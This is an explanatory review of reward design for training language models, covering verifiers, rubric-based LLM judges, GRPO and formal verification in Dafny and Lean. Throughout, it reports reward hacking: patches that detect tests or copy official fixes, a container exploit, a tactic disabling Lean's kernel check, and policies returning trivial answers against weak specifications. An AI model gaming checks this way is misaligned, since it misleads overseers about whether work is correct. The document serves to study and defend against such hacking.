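# Rubrics and Verifiers as Rewards for Training Language Models, Including in Formal Verification

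## Rewards, verifiers and rubrics in language model training

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. An automatic procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and training then updates the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, the reward came from a second model that had learned which answers people preferred from comparisons they made. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer instead, for instance by running code against tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. By December 2025, the AI researcher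 Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The reinforcement learning stage has grown quickly since then. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from web text. For Beam, a model from October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and over 100 million attempts. (GPU-hours somewhat overstate the computation, because much of the time is spent generating text.) People cannot grade that many attempts by hand, so the practical choice is between automatic scorers. The policy will learn to produce whatever the scorer rewards, including outputs it rewards by mistake.

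### How a reward changes the policy

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ an answer that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average reward as high as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis (Tan, 2026), contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce a given answer word by word. Under reinforcement learning, an answer can differ from the textbook solution at every word and still earn full reward. This suits mathematics and code, where many different texts are correct. But if the reward is faulty, there is no reference answer to correct the policy.

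A raw reward doesn't settle how hard to push. A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, deals with this by training another model to predict, from a half-finished answer, how much reward will follow. Tan points out that such predictions are difficult when the reward arrives only at the end and depends on whether a whole proof checks. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the predicting model. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and measures each one against the rest:

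$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the model.

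If a model attempts a proof four times and a proof checker accepts only the first attempt, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} \approx 0.433$. The accepted proof therefore gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each rejected one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if one attempt was one line short of a proof. The same happens when all four succeed. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, discards such groups.

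A graded score would tell the four failures apart. Suppose it gives 0.6 to the nearly finished proof and 0.2 to each of the others. The mean is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 0.173, and the advantages come out at 1.73 and −0.58, exactly as before. Dividing by the standard deviation has erased the size of the gap, so a difference of 0.4 moves the policy as much as the difference between a proof and no proof. That is welcome if the 0.4 marks real progress. If it is a quirk of the scorer, GRPO reinforces the quirk at full strength. (A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.)

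### Verifiers, rubrics and judges

A verifier is a program that checks an output and accepts or rejects it. The simplest kind, an answer checker, extracts the final answer from the model's response and tests whether it agrees with the answer in the key, such as 1/2. *What is RLVR?* (Kyars) lists code, proofs, tool use and whole agent environments as other things that programs can check.

A verifier can accept a bad output, which is a false positive, or reject a good one, which is a false negative. Answer checkers mostly produce false negatives. For example, a checker that compares strings will reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Test suites more often accept bad outputs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software bugs with tests for the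 fixes. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from it, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) explain that false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalize correct behaviour. They treat reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task the reward is meant to measure, as a special case of the false positive. An ordinary false positive results from a gap in the tests, whereas reward hacking involves an active search for a shortcut, such as fetching the official fix from the internet.

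For many tasks, such as giving medical advice, no program can check whether an answer is good. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores such answers with a rubric, a list of 7 to 20 weighted criteria for one particular prompt. A rubric for a question about chest pain might list "tells the patient to call emergency services" as essential and "asks how long the pain has lasted" as important, which carries less weight. Another language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If the answer says "get an ambulance now", a competent judge will mark the first criterion as met, but a program that searches for the exact phrase "call emergency services" will not.

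This tolerance also lets wrong answers through. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric training as replacing deterministic checks with a judge's assessments, and calls the judge a verifier too. The shared name obscures the fact that a judge is itself a trained model, with blind spots that a policy can learn to find.

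Gunjal and colleagues note that RLVR is a rubric reward with a single criterion of weight 1. A rubric can also include criteria that programs check. *Rubric as Reward* proposes five criteria for logic problems, and programs decide three of them: the answer, the format and the validity of each step, which the automatic solver Z3 checks. The other two, whether the response uses the premises and whether its reasoning is complete, require judgment. To describe a reward, one therefore has to say how many things it measures and whether a program or a model judges each one.

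### Specifications, Dafny and Lean

Verifiers come closest to perfect in formal verification, where a machine checks each step of a proof that a program or theorem meets its specification (the formal statement of what must hold). Unlike a test suite, which checks only a sample of inputs, a proof covers all of them.

Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in. This Dafny program returns the larger of two whole numbers:

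```
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The two `ensures` lines are the specification, which requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. The code in braces is the implementation. Dafny combines the two into logical conditions, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver, which can prove them in this case without further help from the programmer. Loops are harder to verify because the programmer must also supply loop invariants, facts that stay true on every pass through the loop. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies writing such annotations as the practical bottleneck.

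Acceptance by the verifier means only that the program meets its specification. Without the second `ensures` line, the verifier would also accept a program that returned the larger number plus 1000.

Lean is a proof assistant, a language for stating theorems and writing proofs of them, with a small trusted core, the kernel, that checks the result. A one-line example:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
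```

The text before `:=` states the theorem, that the order of addition doesn't matter for natural numbers, and the text after it is the proof, here a fact from Lean's library. Writing a proof in Lean usually takes more work than in Dafny, because a model has to search for the right lemmas and build the argument explicitly. In Dafny, a few well-chosen annotations are often enough.

In either language a person can trust the proof without reading it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods as a means of human oversight, argues that the reader needs only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which are much smaller than the proof. But a specification can still be long enough for a reader to miss a good deal. Ma and colleagues give a median specification of 16 lines for DafnyBench, which consists largely of textbook algorithms and small libraries. The median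 is 117 lines for SWE-Proof, which models repairs to widely used Python projects.

### Where a check can act

The same checker can serve three purposes. As part of the reward, it provides a verdict that training uses to update the policy's weights. In the harness, the software that runs a model's tools and returns their results, it gives the model feedback during an attempt. For example, the model can submit a program, read that a loop invariant fails, and repair the program without any change to its weights. At release, the checker determines whether a finished output is released.

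Most work on verified code has not used the verifier as a training reward. Ma and colleagues observe that almost all systems call the verifier only at inference time, as an acceptance test or a guide to search, or to filter outputs. Their own training setup uses it for both feedback and reward. The policy works with a live verifier for up to 20 turns, reading the error reports after each attempt, and the policy's best submission counts towards the reward.

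The harm from a false positive depends on where the verifier is used. At release, it lets one bad output through. In the harness, it ends the work too early. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a passing test is not the full specification, and that having something to execute can itself lead to overconfidence. In the reward, the error multiplies because GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi note.

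Trying many candidates per problem weakens this ordering. Tan mentions that Goedel-Prover, a system that writes Lean proofs, tried up to 25,600 candidates on its hardest problems. Because Lean's kernel checks each proof, the extra tries only take more computing time. If the check were instead a test suite that accepts some wrong answers, that many tries would amount to a search for one of them, and the search could find it without any training.

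### The argument for rubrics where a verifier exists

Rubrics entered training as a substitute for tasks without a verifier. A stronger position gives them a role even where a good verifier exists, formal verification included. No single text appears to set this position out in full. It draws on several lines of work, and it comes down to three claims:

1. A rubric can train a better policy than a verifier alone.
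2. A verifier is often more useful in the harness than as the sole reward.
3. A policy can game any of these designs, and each has its own weak point.

One argument for rubrics is that they capture what a pass-or-fail reward leaves out. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, argue that weighted criteria give partial credit where a binary outcome gives none. *Rubric as Reward* adds that a single overall reward poorly distinguishes sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, compared with using a judge that gave a plain score from 1 to 10. This is little evidence about how rubrics compare with verifiers.

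A verifier can give partial credit without a judge. Ma and colleagues built a graded reward from the Dafny verifier's error reports, giving credit for each proof obligation that a program meets. On held-out tasks in which the model writes both code and proof, the resulting policy succeeded 93.5% of the time, against 71.0% when the reward was pass or fail and training was otherwise identical. Finer grading alone is therefore a weak reason to use a rubric instead of the verifier. The case for rubrics depends on whether a judge can score qualities that the verifier can't check, such as whether a program does what its user wanted and not merely what the specification requires, and whether those scores stay reliable when a model is trained to maximize them.

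Tan comes closest to advocating for the harness, concluding that formal verifiers become useful to language models as "sources of reward, feedback, and search control" and not just as checkers, but doesn't rank these uses. The practice of running verifiers only at inference is also weak evidence for the harness, since it may reflect how hard it was to train against a verifier. A fair comparison would hold the model, the verifier and the computing budget fixed and vary only where the check takes place.

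The claim that policies can game these rewards is the easiest to support. Ma and colleagues describe how a policy can satisfy a program verifier by weakening the specification or inserting an assumption that the solver accepts without proof. *Veritas* (2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, without solving any task, because the official tests ran inside a container that the agent could modify. With rubrics, a policy can exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two and finds that a stronger judge does not prevent hacking when the rubric omits important failure modes.

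The Qwen Team sees a trade-off between ways of checking a model's output. Unit tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Judges check more of it, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert reviewers avoid both problems but cannot keep up with the volume. A proof checker fits this scheme only partly. It is far harder than a test suite to fool about whether a proof holds, but it cannot detect when the statement being proved fails to capture the task.

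## Using a proof checker or a test suite as the reward

Training a policy with a verifier takes six steps. The policy receives a prompt and samples several outputs. A script extracts the proof or code from each output, the verifier checks it, and the result is converted to a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An update then makes the passing outputs more likely. The verifier performs only the fourth step, and errors can occur in any of them.

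### A maths answer, a program and a proof

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the usual procedure for mathematics. The model is prompted to reason first and then give its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. It generates 16 outputs per question, a script extracts each answer, and a rule-based checker compares it with the answer key. A correct answer earns the reward even if it was a lucky guess. A second reward of equal weight goes to outputs that put their reasoning inside the required tags. Each training step uses 32 questions, and therefore 512 outputs.

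For a programming-contest problem, the script extracts a program from the policy's output, compiles it, and runs it on prepared test cases to check whether it passes. To repair existing software, the policy edits files in a copy of the project. The harness then turns the edits into a patch and runs the tests on the patched project inside a container. Some of those tests fail before the repair and should pass after it.

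Many things can go wrong in this setting outside the tests. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single training run. One public environment, SWE-Gym, exposed the official fix through the project's version history, and a policy that copies this fix will pass even a perfect test suite. Another, SWE-rebench V2, returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and R2E-Gym included problems with empty statements.

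For a Lean proof, the prompt contains the formal statement and the policy writes what follows `:=`. Lean then checks the statement and proof together, but compiling is not enough to earn a reward. Lean gives only a warning when the placeholder `sorry` replaces a missing proof, and anyone can declare an axiom that asserts the theorem. The acceptance check in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) therefore also requires that a proof use only permitted axioms and leave the statement unchanged. Its developers attacked the check with altered statements, extra imports and reused names that change what a familiar statement means. One attack, a redefinition through custom notation, passed the check.

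*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports a worse gap in a Lean task from the Terminal-Bench 4.1 benchmark. A sham proof passed because a custom tactic (a command that carries out a proof step) had turned off the kernel's type check. The kernel's reliability only helps if the surrounding software runs it on the original statement.

### How the method spread

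Proof checkers served as rewards before the term RLVR existed. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, a system that learned to prove theorems in Lean. A second model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or a disproof of each one, and every proof that Lean verified reinforced its language model. Because AlphaProof could also learn from disproofs, a problem was still useful for training if a translation error had made it false. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the Olympiad problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

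*Tulu 3* (November 2024) used RLVR as a final stage after supervised and preference training. Two months later, DeepSeek applied the method directly to a pretrained model, without those earlier stages, to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The model's reasoning in the experiment was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the reward did not penalize either problem. For the final DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which a program can compute without a judge. This addition slightly reduced performance.

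In theorem proving, Tan traces progress from AlphaProof to Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, and to Seed-Prover 1.5, which solves nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of competition and graduate-level problems. This progress has come from both training against the verifier and extensive search at inference time, so these scores do not measure the effect of the reward alone. In software, training has moved from contest problems to agents that work inside entire projects, and *Avalon-M1*, for example, uses many repositories.

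### Why developers choose verifiers

Checking an output takes very little computation. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four answer checkers by collecting 307,420 verdicts on five machines, without the specialized chips that language models need. Lean is slower, but training setups can limit each check to a matter of seconds. The same output also gets the same verdict every time, at least while the software version stays fixed.

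DeepSeek's developers had another reason for keeping learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks. They had seen policies hack these models during large-scale training. They did use them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to hacking.

Even when a verifier takes little compute to run, building a reliable environment around it can take a lot of work. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of software tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then used a language model to attack 100 of the remaining tasks and found 23 whose tests accepted a wrong patch.

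Proof checkers also give a much stronger guarantee than the other verifiers. Matching a maths answer shows only that two final answers agree, whereas an accepted Lean proof shows that the formal statement follows from the permitted axioms, provided the checks around the kernel hold. A policy can then exploit only flaws in the formal statement (specification hacking).

### When every attempt fails

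A pass-or-fail reward gives GRPO nothing to work with until at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose that a policy proves a certain theorem in 2% of its attempts and that GRPO samples groups of eight. The chance that all eight fail is

$$(1 - 0.02)^8 = 0.98^8 \approx 0.85$$

About 85% of the groups therefore provide no learning signal. In most of the others, exactly one proof passes. That proof gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so a single success changes the policy strongly. Increasing the group size helps only slowly. A group of 16 still has a 72% chance of containing no success, and a group needs 149 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

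For a success rate $p$ and a group of size $G$, the chance that a group gives no signal is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, the probability that all attempts pass or all fail. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that using the average success rate over all prompts in this formula underestimates how often this happens. For example, two prompts with success rates of 0% and 100% average 50%, but neither will ever produce a group with both passes and failures.

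They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using groups of four answers. In one logged run, every answer failed in 55% of the groups and every answer passed in another 14.5%, so more than two thirds of the groups gave no signal. After 200 training steps, accuracy had risen only from 25.5% to 28.4%, averaged over seven runs. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7%.

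Nie and colleagues also tried a rule that gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. Even with groups of four, this brought accuracy to 73.8% on average, although individual runs ranged from 65% to 90%. The rule lets a policy learn from a group in which every answer is wrong, but only what to avoid, and it penalizes a proof that is one line short as much as nonsense. Most of the benefit came from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rose by only 2.2 percentage points.

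According to Google DeepMind, AlphaProof tackled hard problems during the Olympiad by generating variations of the contest problems and continuing to train on them until it found a full solution.

### Credit for single proof steps

Supporters of verifiers have a more direct reply to sparsity, which is that Lean reports where a proof went wrong. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, build a reward from that report. They split each proof into its tactics. A tactic that produces no error is a valid step, even if it leads nowhere. Each tactic then gets a score:

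- 1 if the whole proof passes
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

Every step after the first error gets the lower score because it builds on a proof that already contains a mistake. Kim and Yun subtract the group's average pass rate from each score and add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. They add it only at the first token of each tactic, normally its name, such as `intro` or `apply`, because that choice largely determines how the proof continues.

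In the group of eight failed proofs, a sound step now gets −0.05 and a broken one −0.1, so the policy can learn something from the group. But training still makes the sound steps less likely. If one of the eight proofs passes, the average pass rate is 0.125. A sound step in a failed proof then gets about −0.55 in total and a broken one about −0.60, so most of the penalty is the same for both. One advantage of negative scores is that a policy cannot raise its reward by padding a failed proof with valid but useless steps.

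Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 samples and limited each Lean check to 15 seconds. They tested the models on MiniF2F, which contains competition problems, and ProofNet, which contains undergraduate mathematics. The figures are the percentage of problems for which Lean accepted at least one of 32 or 64 attempts.

| Model | Benchmark | Attempts | Before training | Pass-or-fail reward | With step rewards |
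|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 32 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 64 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 32 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 64 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 32 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 64 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 32 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
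| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 64 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

Step rewards did better than the pass-or-fail reward in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. The average gain was just under 0.9 percentage points, and some of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing which step failed. In one variant, Kim and Yun gave sound and broken steps the same penalty, which discards that information. Trained this way, STP-Lean solved 57.7% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts, slightly more than with the full method, but it scored a point lower on ProofNet. Some of the benefit may therefore come from penalizing failures that plain GRPO ignores, much as the fixed +1 and −1 rule does.

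The graded Dafny reward of Ma and colleagues had a far larger effect, although on different tasks, so the benefit of partial credit seems to depend heavily on how the reward is designed. Lean reports whether a step is valid but not whether it brings the proof closer to completion, and no choice of scores can supply that missing information.

### How often answer checkers are wrong

In an audit by Xin, cited by Gupta and Joshi, maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers equivalent to the correct one. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop at the end, so every rejection was a false negative.

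The two lowest scores, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from the same software library, Math-Verify, with different settings. In its default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Another checker scored 87.3%, and all its failures were rewrites for which it returned no verdict. It also accepted some wrong answers because it tolerated errors of up to 0.01%. When the correct answer was 10,000 or more, an answer that was off by one passed.

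These percentages don't measure how often a policy loses reward for a correct answer, because real models don't produce such rewrites at equal rates. Some of the reference answers were also synthetic, and excluding them narrows the range to 57.5% to 88.3%. In one study of actual model outputs cited by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500. On general-science questions, where answers are less uniform, rule-based checkers recognized only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

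### How often test suites are wrong

The 28.5% figure for SWE-bench Verified needs a correction. It comes from the first version of Rajan's audit, in which Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write wrong patches that would pass the tests. The model produced passing patches for 14 of 49 tasks, or 28.6%. Rajan later compared each patch with the official fix and found that for three of those tasks, every passing patch was the official fix, which leaves 11 tasks, or 22.4%. One of the remaining patches skips the repair only when it finds particular test functions on the call stack.

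The result depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. Rajan's main figure includes any patch that behaves differently from the official fix on some input, though a few of these could be legitimate alternatives. A stricter count includes only differences on cases the bug report describes.

| Attacker | Different on any input | Different on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
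| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row is the closest match to training conditions, because a policy in training would not see the official fix. All 49 tasks come from two software projects, so these rates are not representative of test suites in general.

For training, the rate at which ordinary attempts wrongly pass matters more than what an attacker can get past the tests. Rajan checked 873 attempts that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch behaved differently from the official fix on a case in the bug report, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the total to be wrong. The same procedure gave 5.4% for a second public dataset, and a similar one gave 2.3% for a third. No person labelled these cases. Some of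 the wrong patches look deliberate, such as one that detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table.

Test suites can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified had tests that rejected correct solutions. A policy trained on such tasks would lose reward for some correct solutions.

### Checkers that test only part of the task

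A checker can run correctly and still test too little. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that separates them, such as that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. The checker tested only whether the rule labeled those trains correctly, so an answer that just listed the eastbound trains also passed.

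On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 Nano gave such answers 184 times, while the larger GPT-5 did so once. The models not trained with RLVR never did. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training to establish the cause. But Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of an open model, and only the copy whose checker tested labels alone began giving such answers.

The other copy's checker renamed the trains before testing the rule. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of train names does not. The label checker did not test whether an answer was general. A second program could do so without a judge because the task has an exact definition of a general rule. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a software patch does what its user wanted, because that has no exact definition.

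## Proofs that pass against a weak specification

A proof checker establishes that a proof proves the statement written in the file, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, follow a Lean benchmark problem through five steps: someone poses it in ordinary language, a person or a model translates it into Lean, a prover writes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and the harness reports a score. The kernel provides certainty only at the fourth step.

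Tan notes that the verifier's reward depends only on whether a program meets the specification in the file, which may differ from the intended one. A program that meets the written specification without doing the task therefore receives the same reward as a real solution.

When the statement to be proved is weak, a policy can exploit the reward without tricking the proof checker. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that presents RLVR as effectively free of reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That premise is nearly true for a well-built Lean or Dafny setup, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking through weak statements.

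### A policy that learned to return zero

Tan ran into this problem while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to write verified Dafny programs. The tasks were Dafny versions of problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Tan used 618 for training and held back 265 for validation. Each prompt contained a plain-language description, a formal specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body. The model wrote eight versions of the body for each training prompt, and GRPO compared them.

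The reward had three levels:

- 1.0 if the program compiled, verified and passed an anti-cheating check
- 0.1 if it compiled and passed the anti-cheating check but did not verify
- 0 otherwise

The anti-cheating check compared the program's preconditions (`requires` clauses, which state what must be true of the inputs) and postconditions (`ensures` clauses) with the originals, ignoring whitespace. It also rejected programs that contained `assume false`, which lets the verifier prove anything, or `{:verify false}`, which turns verification off.

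The average validation reward was 0.022 before training, peaked at 0.581 at step 430, and had fallen to 0.539 when training ended at step 500, while the reward on the training tasks kept rising to 0.752. Because failed programs that compiled earned partial credit, the peak reward corresponds to a pass rate between about 53%, if every failed program compiled, and 58%, if none did. After roughly 200,000 calls to the verifier, a model that had verified almost nothing succeeded on more than half of the validation tasks.

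Tan then read what the policy had written. The training software had saved the outputs for five validation prompts at every checkpoint. Many of the verified programs were very short, and over the course of training the outputs settled into the same few lines. Here is one of them, for a task called Cowbell Packing, without the precondition:

```
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
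  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny correctly accepts the program because 0 is not negative. `n`, `k` and `L` don't appear in the postcondition, so a method that returned 7 for every input would also pass.

In a second task, Farm-area, the specification contained the answer. Again without the preconditions:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

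method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

For a 5 by 4 farm, the helper function computes 20 − 5 − 4 + 1 = 12. The method must return whatever the helper returns, so the policy just called the helper.

Tan treats both cases as specification hacking, but they cause different problems. The program that returns 0 would give wrong answers to anyone who relied on it. The farm program is correct for every valid input, but it harms training, because the policy earns full reward for copying a name from the prompt and gets no practice in working out an algorithm.

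Neither program changes the specification or uses a forbidden construct, so both pass the anti-cheating check. Tan also defines a hack rate, the share of verified programs that do either, and by that measure both programs count as honest solutions.

The partial credit caused a milder distortion. If no program in a group verifies and only one compiles, GRPO reinforces that one as strongly as it would reinforce the only verified program in a group. Tan observed the policy drifting towards templates that compile whether or not they verify.

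Five prompts can show how the policy obtained reward but not how often it did so that way, so nobody knows how much of the 0.581 came from weak or leaky contracts. One reason for suspicion is that Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five attempts per task, verified only 36.9% of the APPS tasks in the benchmark Tan took them from. But training on Dafny could also give a small model a real advantage over a general one.

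### Filtering the tasks

To address this, Tan changed the tasks and kept the verifier. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark, which includes the APPS tasks and seven other sources. It gave each task three scores from 0 to 3, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, how much of the solution the specification leaked, and how difficult the task was.

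Tan kept tasks with a faithfulness score of at least 2 and a difficulty score of at least 1. The limit for leakage is unclear because the formula in the thesis lists faithfulness twice, the second time with a threshold of 1. The second entry appears to be a mistake for leakage, but Tan writes only that some leakage was allowed. The filter left 1,149 tasks, of which Tan used 919 for training and held out 230.

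Only 29% of the APPS tasks survived the filter, the lowest share of any source, compared with 66% of the DafnyBench tasks. The filter removed easy tasks as well as badly specified ones, so these figures don't measure how common weak specifications are. But they suggest that the first run used one of the least suitable parts of the benchmark.

On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward fell over the same period, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline. Tan's abstract reports the final figure as a 9.7% pass rate. But programs that compiled but did not verify still received a reward of 0.1, so a policy could score 0.097 if 97% of its programs compiled and none verified.

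The second run used harder tasks from more sources and required a different output format, so the drop from 0.581 to 0.247 does not measure how much of the first result was due to hacking. In Tan's interpretation, filtering made the reward more faithful to the intended tasks but also sparser. Tasks with weak contracts had given an untrained policy easy early successes, and without some successes GRPO has little to learn from. In the next experiment, Tan gave the policy the verifier's errors and let it try again.

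The filter is in effect a rubric with three criteria, which a judge applied to tasks instead of outputs. The judge scored each task once, before training, so the policy could not learn to exploit the judge's errors.

### When a model writes the specification

Tan's experiment used a fixed specification. If the model also writes the specification, the verifier's acceptance is even weaker evidence of correctness, because the model chooses what to prove.

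*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 generated specifications for Java methods, all accepted by the verifier OpenJML. Most came from six language models given various prompts. Of all the specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of those were just the original method with no annotations. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the code.

Other specifications were weak in less obvious ways. One method swaps the case of a letter, returning `A` for `a`, and leaves other characters unchanged. A model wrote a contract that only required the result for a lowercase letter to be some capital letter, so returning `Q` for `a` would also satisfy it. The contract's precondition also excluded characters such as `+`, which the method handles correctly. To repair this contract, a model would have to strengthen the postcondition and weaken the precondition,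 but the verifier's acceptance doesn't indicate that either change is needed.

To find such faults automatically, Misu and colleagues first run the method to obtain correct pairs of inputs and outputs. They then replace the method's body with a stub that fixes particular values, and ask the verifier to prove or refute the contract for those values. This gives four scores:

- how often the postcondition accepts correct outputs
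- how often it rejects altered outputs, such as a number that is too high by 1
- how often the precondition admits valid inputs
- how often it excludes inputs on which the method fails

An empty postcondition, `ensures true`, gets a perfect score for accepting correct outputs and zero for rejecting altered ones. Of the accepted specifications, 65.2% passed at least three quarters of the checks on correct outputs, 40.1% passed that share of the checks on altered outputs, and only 35.6% did both. These scores are approximate because they use only five input-output pairs per method. They matched the verdict of two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications.

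Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use a language model, showed the widest gap between acceptance and quality. It generates many annotations from templates and deletes those that the verifier refutes. OpenJML accepted its output for 94.2% of the methods in one benchmark, far more than for any language model, but only 2% of the methods got an adequate postcondition. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so Houdini never deletes one, and contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, and the proof held only because no inputs remained to check. Houdini involves no training, so selecting for acceptance was enough to produce these vacuous specifications.

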